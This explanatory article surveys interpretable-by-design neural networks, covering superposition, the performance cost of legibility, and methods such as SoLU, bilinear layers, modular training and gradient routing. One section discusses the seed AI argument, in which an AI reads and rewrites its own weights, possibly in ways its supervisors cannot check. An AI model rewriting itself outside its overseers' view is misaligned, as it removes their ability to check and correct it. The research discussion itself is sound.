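# Interpretable-by-design neural networks: what legibility costs and whether it makes AI easier to rewrite

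## What does it mean for a neural network to be legible, and why does it bear on self-rewriting AI?

A neural network is legible by design when its makers build or train it so that a reader can follow its computation by looking at the parts that carry it out. Researchers also call these networks "intrinsically" or "inherently" interpretable. Most networks are not legible in this way. Their makers choose an architecture and a training procedure, which then sets millions or billions of numbers that no person picked. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Interest in legible networks comes mostly from people who want to check AI systems before relying on them. Legibility also bears on the older question of whether an AI could improve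 itself by reading and rewriting its own workings.

### Inside a neural network

A neural network computes with weights and activations. A weight is a learned number on a connection between two units, called neurons, and it stays fixed once training ends. An activation is a neuron's value on a particular input. A neuron multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. In a dense model, almost every weight is nonzero and every input uses almost every weight, so tracing one neuron's value back a single layer can mean looking at thousands of terms.

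Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. This list is the beginning of the token's residual stream, a running record that passes through all the layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a block of ordinary neurons, which works on each token separately. Both blocks take the stream as input and add their output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token that could come next.

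Networks built this way train well but are hard to read. All the blocks add to the same stream, so a late layer may depend on something an early layer added, mixed in with everything other layers have added since. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards but has 12 layers, a stream 768 numbers wide and about 124 million weights.

Training starts from random weights. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the loss measures how bad the prediction was. For one token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Gradient descent then computes whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss,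 and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. This repeats over a very large amount of text. Nothing in the procedure rewards a tidy layout, so ordinary training does nothing to separate two unrelated jobs that can share a neuron without hurting the predictions.

### Superposition

Jobs do end up sharing neurons, and a small example shows how. Suppose a model has to keep track of three features of a passage (it is in French, it is computer code, it is about chess) but has only two units to store them in. It can give each feature its own pattern across the two units:

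| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Chess | −0.5 | −0.87 |

These patterns can be drawn as three arrows 120 degrees apart. A later neuron tests for a feature by using that feature's pattern as its weights and turning negative results into zero. The French detector outputs 1 on a French passage. On code or chess, its sum is −0.5, which becomes zero. The other two detectors work the same way, so three features fit into two units as long as only one appears at a time. In a French article about chess, the two patterns add, and both detectors output 0.5 instead of 1.

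Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons by letting the features overlap. It leaves units polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, whereas a monosemantic unit responds to only one. A person who looks only at unit 1 and sees −0.5 cannot tell code from chess. Ablation, which means switching a part off to see what depends on it, doesn't isolate one feature here either. With unit 2 set to zero, the code and chess detectors both read 0.25 on either kind of passage, so the model can no longer tell the two apart. Overlap also lets a network of a given size store more features, which is one reason to expect legible networks to perform worse.

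Some neurons in ordinarily trained networks are easy to interpret. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers around 2015 went through the neurons of language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, though nobody had trained the networks to produce such neurons. But ordinary training doesn't guarantee that other neurons will be as clear, or that the clear ones account for much of what the network does.

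### Explaining a network afterwards, or building it to be read

Post-hoc interpretability tries to explain an already trained network with separate tools. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that learns to detect a concept in the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It learns to express the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary, and researchers hope that each entry stands for one feature. The sum never matches the activations exactly, so the explanation describes an approximation of the model. Researchers can get firmer evidence about an internal part by changing it and watching the output, but Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*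 that many such local findings are hard to combine into an account of the whole.

The same survey distinguishes the two approaches with a test it calls causal necessity. A design counts as intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path that produces the output, so that modifying them changes what the model does. A sparse autoencoder used for analysis fails this test because the model runs exactly as before when the autoencoder is removed.

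The generalized additive model, a statistical method from the 1980s, passes easily. It predicts with a sum of curves, one for each input:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

If the model estimates house prices, one curve might show the contribution of floor area and another that of the building's age. Each curve can be drawn on a sheet of paper, and redrawing it changes the predictions by exactly the amount redrawn. Because the model only adds these separate contributions, it can't express an effect that depends on area and age jointly. Later versions add a term for each pair of inputs, but a thousand inputs make 499,500 pairs. For a long time most legible models were of this kind, and they were too limited for language.

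Causal necessity is a useful but lenient test. The neurons of a dense network also lie on the path to the output, so the result depends on what counts as "readable", which the test does not define. Nor does it specify how much of the output must pass through the readable parts. A concept bottleneck, for example, is a layer that forces a prediction to pass through labelled concepts. One part of the network turns the input into concept scores c, and another turns the scores into the answer, y = f(c). Because the labels rarely capture everything relevant, accuracy tends to suffer, and some designers add a side channel z that carries unlabelled information, giving y = f(c, z). Editing a concept score still changes the answer, so the design passes the test, even though the answer may now depend mostly on z. Gao and colleagues count these hybrids as intrinsic designs that give up some fidelity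 for capability. To judge whether an explanation is faithful, in the sense of describing what the model really computes, a reader also needs to know how much of the computation bypasses the readable parts.

### Four senses of "legible"

Researchers use the word for several different properties, and a network can have one of them without the rest.

The most demanding sense of legibility is readable weights, which means that a person can point to a single connection and say what it contributes. Designers try to achieve this by setting most weights to exactly zero, so that few connections remain to read, or by replacing each weight with a curve that a person can plot.

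Having readable components is a less demanding form of legibility. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and a log of its choices shows which experts handled which token. Gao and colleagues accurately describe this as a traceable computational pathway, but each expert on it is normally a dense network, so we can know that expert 12 handled a line of code without knowing what it did with the code.

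A concept bottleneck gives a network readable concepts at its output, so a person can inspect the last step. For example, they can see that a content filter blocked a message because the message scored high on "threat" and low on "joke". But how the network arrived at those scores is as obscure as in any other model.

In the remaining sense, a network is legible if an AI can read it, even though a person can't. An earlier form of this idea appears in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a painter without a visual cortex, because people have no sense organ for code and must reason about it step by step. He proposed giving an AI a "codic modality", a module that would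 perceive structure in code as directly as people perceive shapes. He was writing about programs, but the idea also applies to weights. A network might have an orderly structure that a machine could search and use, even if it is too large or too strange for any person to follow.

### The seed AI argument

Yudkowsky also made the classical argument linking legibility to self-improvement. In *Re: seed AI*, a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (1999) said that he had invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The understanding matters as much as the rewriting, because any program with access to its own files can change them, but most random changes to a working program break it. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called understanding program architectures "the main requirement for rewriting your own program". He argued that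 an AI without it could make its existing routines faster but could not write itself new abilities. He cited as a precedent EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb but could not program new domains for itself.

*Levels of Organization* describes the loop. At first, human programmers build every component of the AI. Then the AI improves one component, which becomes partly its own work. Any later gain in the AI's general ability also makes it better at designing its components, so it can return to the same one and improve it further. Yudkowsky contrasted a seed AI, whose improvements would feed back into its ability to improve itself, with human culture, in which knowledge accumulates quickly while the brains that produce it stay much the same.

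Whether the loop takes off depends on how much improvement each round produces. The 1998 essay describes this as a slope: more intelligence lets the AI make its code more efficient, and more efficient code yields more intelligence, but the process stalls wherever the slope is close to flat. If each gain leads to another half as large, the total never exceeds twice the first gain. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the total keeps growing until something else runs out. Yudkowsky did not claim that the second case was certain, and wrote in the 2002 paper that a first round of improvement need not make a further round possible and that human programmers would probably dominate the early phases.

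The paper also describes four levels at which an AI might understand its own code. At the lowest, it can only do what an optimizing compiler does, making a program run faster without changing the method. At the second, it understands what code is for, and would recognise two different implementations of the same data structure as doing the same job. At the third, it can connect a measure of its own thinking, such as how quickly a relevant concept comes up, to the algorithm responsible. At the highest, it can invent a new mental process and fit it into the whole. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), another mailing-list post, puts a phase of "unintelligent self-modification" before any of this self-understanding, so even the classical account allowed some self-improvement without comprehension. Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete, but by then the argument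 was circulating independently of him.

### Why trained weights seemed to break the argument

The seed AI in these texts consists of code that somebody wrote, with functions that have names and purposes. A trained network consists of source code and weights. A few hundred lines of source code are enough to define and train a small transformer. An AI that read those lines would learn how its training worked but almost nothing about how it translates French or plays chess. Those abilities are in the weights, which have no names, comments or marked boundaries. Superposition makes the weights even harder to rewrite. In the two-unit example, sharpening the model's recognition of code by changing how it writes to unit 2 would also disturb its recognition of chess.

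The objection from opaque weights is that an AI with access to its own weights can copy them, change them and run the result, but cannot predict what an edit will do before trying it. This keeps the AI near the bottom of Yudkowsky's scale, where it can compress or speed up the network but cannot trace a weakness in its thinking to the part responsible.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length plan for building benevolent AI, Yudkowsky (2001) treated opacity as something that might limit an AI's ability to rewrite itself, but advised designers not to rely on it. His table of assumptions that a careful designer should avoid depending on includes an entry that groups "self-opaque neural nets" with an AI that lacks the skill to rewrite its goal system fully. The safer assumption, according to the table, is that the AI understands its goal system and can change it at will.

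A legible network might restore the missing premise. Suppose French, code and chess each had their own unit and nearly all other connections were zero. To get better at recognising chess, an AI could find the chess unit, list the handful of connections that feed it and propose a change. It could then check from the connections alone whether the change would affect French. That is much closer to editing a program than to adjusting millions of numbers by trial and error. The AI would still have to think of a better design, and Yudkowsky himself warned that being able to invent algorithms does not mean inventing good ones. An AI can also make progress without reading the weights, by working on the program that trains its successor.

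How much of the premise legibility restores depends on what "legible" means. Readable weights would restore the most, because they expose the mechanism. Readable components might let an AI replace a whole module without understanding how it works inside, while readable concepts at the output would let it adjust final decisions and little else. A network readable only to an AI would meet all the requirements of the seed AI argument, but the people supervising that AI could check its edits no better than they can with a dense model today.

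## Why might a legible network perform worse?

A legible network may perform worse because it gives up superposition, which lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. It may also lose information, because whatever its readable parts can't express never reaches the output. Adding neurons can make up for the lost capacity but can't recover this information.

### What overlap saves

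The smallest example has two features and one unit. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. A network without overlap can store only one feature, so it makes an error whenever the other is present, which happens with probability p. A network with overlap can write +1 for one feature and −1 for the other, so the sign shows which one is present. The two values cancel out only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². The network then misses both, so it makes 2p² errors on average. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, works through this case and shows that overlap produces fewer errors whenever p is below one half. If each feature is present 1% of the time, overlap reduces the average number of errors from 0.01 to 0.0002.

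Networks learn such codes in training without being designed to. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer units and then reconstruct them (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). When five features were always active, a network with two units kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

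Another experiment passed ten features through five neurons. The researchers trained 1,000 networks for each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss, so these are the best solutions they found, not typical ones:

| How often each feature is active | How the best network uses its five neurons |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Each neuron carries one feature |
| 20–50% | Three neurons carry one feature each; two share three more |
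| 12% | One neuron carries one feature; four share six more |
| 5–8% | All five neurons share eight features |
| 4% or less | Each feature has its own pair of neurons, and the pairs overlap |

The same shift appeared when the networks had to compute something. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method needs two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. Each neuron still represented a single feature when features were active 30% of the time, but every neuron represented many features when that fell to 0.1%.

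The researchers could remove superposition from their toy networks by penalising large activations, but this increased the loss. They expected a "large performance cost" from doing the same in a language model with a fixed number of neurons, because many of the features it uses are extremely rare. For example, language models had learned about several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens.

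### A layer with 400 features

Suppose a layer has to represent 400 features, each active on 1% of inputs, so that about four are active at once. One neuron per feature takes 400 neurons. With 100 neurons the features' patterns must overlap, and a result called the Welch bound limits how small the overlap can be. Here the overlap of two patterns is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Among d patterns in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap, positively or negatively, by

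√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

or more. For 400 patterns in 100 dimensions this is about 0.087.

In an ideal arrangement, every pair would overlap by exactly that much. With four features active, the detector for an inactive feature would then read at most 4 × 0.087, or about 0.35, and the detector for an active feature would read at least 1 − 3 × 0.087, or about 0.74. Any threshold between these values would separate active from inactive features without error. A threshold of 0.55 works for up to six active features, which covers about 89% of inputs. Errors are possible on the other 11%, though positive and negative overlaps will often cancel. A trained network would not reach this ideal, but 100 neurons may well be enough.

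If every layer has to be four times wider to make the network legible, the network needs more than four times the storage and arithmetic. A dense matrix between two layers of 100 neurons has 10,000 weights, while one between two layers of 400 has 160,000, so it needs sixteen times as much of both.

### Computing with overlapping features

A network must also compute new features from the ones it has stored. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that computes, for every pair of features, whether both are present. The legible solution gives each pair its own neuron, so 400 features require 79,800 neurons. Each neuron adds its two inputs and subtracts 1, so the result is positive only if both features are present.

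Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, and the neuron fires when any two of them are present. To check for a particular pair, the next layer averages all the neurons connected to both features. Other features also activate some of these neurons, but averaging keeps the error small as long as few features are active. The number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. If the inputs themselves overlap, it grows roughly as the square root of the number of features.

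These savings appear only in enormous networks. Shi and colleagues point out that the main term for inputs without overlap is the eighth power of a logarithm, which comes to about 25 billion neurons for a million features. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so the construction could use about a twentieth as many neurons as there are pairs, ignoring constants. For 400 features, the term is about 31 million, hundreds of times more than the 79,800 neurons of the legible solution.

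Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on how far overlap can reduce the number of neurons a network needs. One of their tasks is to output features in a prescribed order. For 400 features there are 400! possible orders, so the network's weights need log₂(400!), or about 2,900 bits, to specify the right one. In general, m features need on the order of m log m bits. A layer of n neurons has n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least on the order of √(m log m). Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The paper also gives a construction that comes close to this limit.

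Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them, because the number of features that n neurons can store grows exponentially with n. Doubling a layer's width squares the number of features it can store but only about quadruples the number it can compute. With one feature per neuron, doubling the width doubles both. The limit on computation applies to an architecture that must be able to handle every task in a family of tasks, so a network built for one function may need fewer neurons.

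Neither result shows that training finds such efficient computations, and Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about whether it does. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a simple nonlinear function to 100 features. It beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features in the target, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained on the clean task and found that the usual squared-error loss again produced a network that handled half the features and ignored the rest. The network shared its neurons across features only when they penalised large errors more heavily, and each feature then used five to seven neurons. Ordinary training readily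 stores features in superposition, but how much it computes that way may depend on the task and the loss.

### What readable parts leave out

A legible network can also lose information that its readable parts don't represent. The content filter that scores messages for "threat" and "joke", for example, decides from those scores alone. If 1,000 messages get identical scores and 700 of them are harmless, the filter must treat all 1,000 the same way, so it gets at least 300 wrong, however large the network that computes the scores. A side channel would let the missing information through, but it would make the filter less legible. A designer can add concepts instead, but someone has to think of them and usually has to label examples.

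A feature may also be impossible to represent with a single unit. Engels and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that some language models represent days and months as points on a circle in two dimensions. Moving a point changed the model's answers to questions about dates. A unit with a single value cannot represent a two-dimensional circle. A legible design could use a separate unit for each day, but it would then need extra connections to record that Sunday is next to Monday. It is still unclear whether such a circle is one feature or several correlated ones.

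### Superposition and the gains from size

Overlap between features might also help explain why larger language models predict better. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks to store 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and adjusted a training setting to control how much the features overlapped. With strong overlap, the loss was inversely proportional to the network's width m across a wide range of feature frequencies, because when many features share m dimensions, their squared overlaps average about 1/m.

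With little overlap, the network represented the most common features and left out the rest, and its loss was proportional to the total frequency of the features it left out. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, that total shrinks roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by about 13% with little overlap and by half with strong overlap. Without overlap, the network would have to be 32 times wider to halve its loss. If real models behave like this, a design that forbids overlap falls further behind as networks grow.

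Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion weights. After they subtracted the part of the loss that does not depend on size, the remainder fell as 1/m^0.91, where m is the model's width. This is close to the 1/m they predicted for models with strong superposition. They suggest encouraging superposition to make smaller models perform better, whereas designers of legible networks try to reduce it.

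But the evidence covers only part of the model. The researchers treated each token as a feature and measured overlap only in the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into predictions. Larger models also tend to have more layers, so some of the improvement may come from better processing. The matching exponent makes superposition a plausible cause of the gains from size, but nobody has shown that removing superposition from a large language model would slow those gains.

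### Many accurate models, some of them simple

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument that interpretable models need not be less accurate. When data are limited, she argued, many different models usually predict about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. Her examples include COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A short list of rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. Her argument does not guarantee that a simple, accurate model exists, and finding one can take a great deal of computation.

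Legible design works best for tabular data such as court or medical records, where each column already means something to a person, such as age or blood pressure. For a table with 20 columns, an additive model with a curve for each column and a term for each pair has 20 curves and 190 pair terms, few enough to inspect. Outcomes like rearrest also depend partly on chance, so extra detail soon stops improving predictions and many models predict nearly equally well.

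Language differs on each of these points. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.25 billion possible pairs, even ignoring order, and a single token often means little without its context, so the network has to build useful features over many layers. Learning rare facts also keeps improving its predictions, so a simpler model that leaves them out has a higher loss. Rudin's argument therefore shows that legibility doesn't always reduce accuracy, but it gives little reason to expect a simple language model to perform as well as a dense one.

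### Illegibility that saves nothing

Some of what makes dense networks hard to read brings no benefit. For example, two features might have perpendicular patterns that sit at 45 degrees to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features even though they don't interfere, and rotating the patterns to line up with the neurons would make the neurons readable without losing anything. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights sometimes put two features on the same neuron, and training left them there.

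If a polysemantic solution is partly an accident of training, a different training run might avoid it. Jermyn and colleagues tested this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) and found that training could reach either a monosemantic or a polysemantic solution, depending on the path it took. In the monosemantic solutions, the constants that neurons add to their sums tended to be moderately negative. Steering training towards such constants made small networks more monosemantic without raising the loss. Wider layers also helped, but required more computation.

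Making a network more legible sometimes improves its accuracy. Kong and colleagues (2026; also covered by Shi and colleagues) split individual neurons into several, each with fewer connections, while keeping the total number of nonzero weights fixed. On logical tasks, the neurons became less polysemantic and accuracy rose. Splitting neurons at random worked almost as well as splitting them carefully, so much of the benefit probably came from the extra width and sparser connections.

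All of these networks are far simpler than a language model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, concluded that engineering monosemanticity "has proven challenging" and might be impractical without orders of magnitude more compute.

### Making width cheaper

A legible network needs less compute if it can skip the neurons and connections it isn't using. Elhage and colleagues argue that the real constraint is the amount of arithmetic, not the number of neurons. In the 400-feature example, only about four neurons in the legible layer are active at once. A computer that skipped the inactive ones would do about 4 × 400 = 1,600 multiplications to feed the next layer, compared with 10,000 for the dense layer of 100 neurons. The researchers think savings this large are probably too optimistic, but they show that a wider network need not be slower in principle.

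A legible network can also leave out most of its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) widened their models while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant. Adler and Shavit's counting argument suggests that this need not waste information. A legible layer that puts 400 features in a prescribed order is four times as wide as the 100-neuron layer, but it needs only one connection per neuron. Listing where those connections come from takes about 3,500 bits, not much more than the minimum of about 2,900 that any network would need for this task. In practice, much of the saving from absent connections disappears because current hardware is built for dense matrices and gains little from scattered zeros.

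## What happens when training pushes a network towards modules or sparse activity?

Designers can keep an ordinary network and change only one part of it, such as the function its neurons apply, the form of a layer, or the way training adjusts the weights. Some of these changes make networks easier to read with little downside. But measures of legibility, such as the share of neurons that look readable or the share of connections that stay inside a cluster, can improve while the computation stays hard to follow.

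### Softmax linear units

In a standard transformer, each neuron applies its function to its own sum and ignores its neighbours. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced this function with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's sum by a fraction that depends on all the sums in the layer:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

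Suppose two patterns of activity in a layer of eight neurons have equal overall strength (their squares add up to 16). One puts 4 on a single neuron, and the other puts 2 on each of four neurons. After SoLU, the single neuron still has about 3.5, but the four neurons have only 0.44 each. SoLU shrinks a spread-out feature much more than a feature with its own neuron, which creates pressure during training to give features their own neurons.

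On its own, this change made the models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the larger ones lost more performance. The researchers removed this penalty by adding a LayerNorm, a standard step that shifts and rescales a layer's activations to a fixed average and spread. In the example, LayerNorm gives the two patterns equal strength again. A spread-out feature is then at a disadvantage only when a feature with its own neuron is active at the same time.

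With LayerNorm, SoLU models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion weights performed as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size, a difference of about 0.01 nats of loss in most cases. To measure legibility, researchers looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. A neuron passed if they could find, in one or two minutes, a single rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of neurons that passed from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose from 33% to 42%, but with 60 neurons from each model, a difference that small could easily be chance.

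The test also didn't cover weaker activations. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Many more of its weak activations were unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before. The team concluded that LayerNorm was probably reintroducing superposition through small activations, where a reader might not notice it. In a later note, they wrote that the test was probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models, especially once designers start optimising for it.

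Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, used chess to measure interpretability without relying on human impressions. They trained eight-layer models on written records of games. For each of a set of facts about the board, they found the neuron that predicted it best, then averaged these neurons' scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with wide layers scored 0.53. A narrower model combined with a sparse autoencoder, with a similar total number of weights, scored 0.45. Making fewer neurons active usually raised the score too, but the sparsest models did not always score best. The measure counts only the best neuron for each fact.

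### Bilinear layers

Ordinary neurons are hard to analyse from their weights alone, because their function typically blocks some sums and lets others through. A bilinear layer drops this function. Each neuron instead computes two weighted sums of the same input x and multiplies them:

h = (w · x)(v · x)

Every output of the layer is then a weighted sum of products of two inputs:

y = Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

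The table of numbers Q shows how strongly each pair of inputs acts together, and anyone can calculate it from the weights without running the network. A standard piece of linear algebra, the eigendecomposition, then rewrites the same output as a sum of squares:

y = Σₖ λₖ (uₖ · x)²

Each uₖ is a pattern of inputs, and λₖ measures how strongly that pattern raises or lowers the output. For instance, a neuron that multiplies a "French" input x₁ by a "chess" input x₂ computes ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², which is positive when the inputs have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. If only a few of the λₖ are large, a reader can understand the output from a few patterns.

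Pearce and colleagues (2024) found that a few patterns did dominate in image classifiers and small language models. They used the weights alone to construct images that fooled a classifier. They also reported that bilinear layers performed competitively with ordinary ones. But the method explains only one layer at a time, and stacking two bilinear layers produces products of four inputs. In a language model, the inputs are entries of the residual stream, which usually mean nothing on their own. For a stream 768 numbers wide, Q has 295,296 distinct entries for every output.

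A more recent design also leaves out the neurons' activation function but makes the layer extremely sparse. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) describes layers with a huge pool of neurons and a gate that picks a few for each token. Each chosen neuron computes a weighted sum of the input, and the layer multiplies each result by its gate weight and adds them up. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the layer's weights were active on any one token.

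Once the gate has chosen, the rest of the layer is a simple linear map. In models of up to 4 billion weights, the new layers predicted text better than ordinary dense ones given equal compute. Putting a conventional function back into the neurons of a model with 1.2 billion weights raised its loss by 0.13 to 0.15 nats.

The evidence on legibility comes from a much smaller, four-layer model trained on children's stories. Schug compared the sets of neurons that the gate selected for different tokens. Character names had similar sets, and the set for "dog" resembled those for other animals. For "wore", the closest matches had no apparent connection. Similar sets suggest that the model reuses neurons for related jobs, but they don't show why the gate selected those neurons or what each one contributes.

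### Penalising long connections

Training can also reward a network for having a simple layout. In brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced, each neuron has a position in space and long connections cost more than short ones:

total loss = prediction loss + λ Σ d|w|

Here w is the weight of a connection, d is its length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar term penalizes the constants that neurons add to their sums. The penalty pushes unneeded weights towards zero and moves neurons that work together closer to each other. Periodically, the procedure also swaps two neurons in the same layer if this shortens the wiring. Each neuron keeps its connections when it moves, so a swap doesn't change what the network computes.

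On simple tasks, the resulting layouts matched the structure of the problem. For example, when two outputs depended on different inputs, the network split into two separate parts. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, which means about a third more errors. On three formula-fitting tasks, the error grew by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11, though it stayed small. All the networks were small enough to train on a laptop-class processor within two hours.

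Modules that look separate don't always do separate jobs. Liu and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 59, which means that counting starts again from zero after 58. A drawing of the network showed three distinct branches. Removing one branch reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the branch. If each branch had handled its own share of the sums, the other sums should have stayed correct. The researchers concluded that the branches work together on each answer, somewhat like voters. The drawings can also mislead because weak connections, which are still part of the network, appear as lines too thin to see.

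### Rewarding separate clusters

Other researchers measured modularity directly from the weights. One common measure, the n-cut, divides the neurons into clusters and adds up the share of each cluster's connection weight that leads outside it. A lower n-cut means the clusters are more separate from each other.

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) includes a control experiment that shows how easily this measure can mislead. The researchers trained networks on random data, which contained nothing to learn, then pruned them by deleting small weights. The networks became more clusterable, but no more so than random networks with the same distribution of weights, so pruning had improved the score without forming useful modules. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) made clusterability part of training, and small networks became more clusterable with little loss of accuracy.

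Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues later tested whether such clusters do different jobs. They first tried to divide ordinarily trained networks into clusters and found the clusters heavily entangled. They then trained networks with an added reward for keeping connections within clusters:

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

With four equal clusters and random weights, C would be about 0.25. On two standard image tasks, training raised it to about 0.99 with little change in the networks' performance. But the clusters were no more specialised in particular tasks than those of ordinary networks.

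The reason is that C measures only where the connections go. For example, a digit classifier could have two completely separate clusters that each recognise all ten digits moderately well, with the last layer adding their scores to get an accurate answer.

The clustered networks still had one advantage, which was their smaller circuits. This is partly because they have fewer connections. Dividing two layers into four equal, isolated clusters removes three quarters of the connections between them. A person or an AI tracing a behaviour would have less to search, but would still have to work out what each cluster does.

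### Confining chosen knowledge to chosen weights

A designer can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what each part of the network should learn. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by changing how training works out its updates. Ordinary training moves backwards through the network and calculates, for each neuron v, how much the loss would change if v's activation changed. Gradient routing multiplies this signal by a mask α that depends on the text:

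g(v) = Σᵤ α(v,u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

Here g is the signal, the sum covers every neuron u that v feeds into, and ∂u/∂v measures how strongly v affects u. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary training. Setting it to 0 blocks the signal, so the current text can't change the weights that rely on that path for their updates, but the network still makes its predictions in the usual way.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 303 million weights and restricted the signal from the word "California" to one entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. That entry also became associated with words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon", whose signals they had not restricted. Adding a number to the entry made the model write about California.

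The separation was less clean when the researchers tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on hazardous-biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons had also been used for general text. Brief extra training repaired most of the general damage. After the researchers then retrained the model on two biology examples, its loss was still 0.18 nats above the original level on the biology texts, compared with 0.03 on web text, so the deleted neurons had held much of the biology knowledge.

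Gradient routing can work even when many of the relevant texts have no label. Once some neurons have learned a subject from labelled texts, they also help the model predict unlabelled texts on that subject, which leaves less for other neurons to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Whenever some labels were missing, gradient routing removed a topic from a small model trained on children's stories better than data filtering, which leaves the labelled texts out of training. But the model also got worse at the other stories, and this effect grew as the researchers routed more data.

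*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) greatly reduces this drawback. The original method blocks signals partway through the network, which also distorts the updates to earlier weights. The new version calculates every update normally, then discards updates to weights that shouldn't change on the current text. For some texts on other subjects, it also switches off the reserved weights so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.

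The researchers tested it on English Wikipedia with a model of 254 million weights. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology, and deleted these parts after training. They reported the results as a compute penalty, where 5% means that an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 5% less computation.

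| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Leave out related subjects too | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Route biology, then delete its weights | 99% | 38% | 5% |

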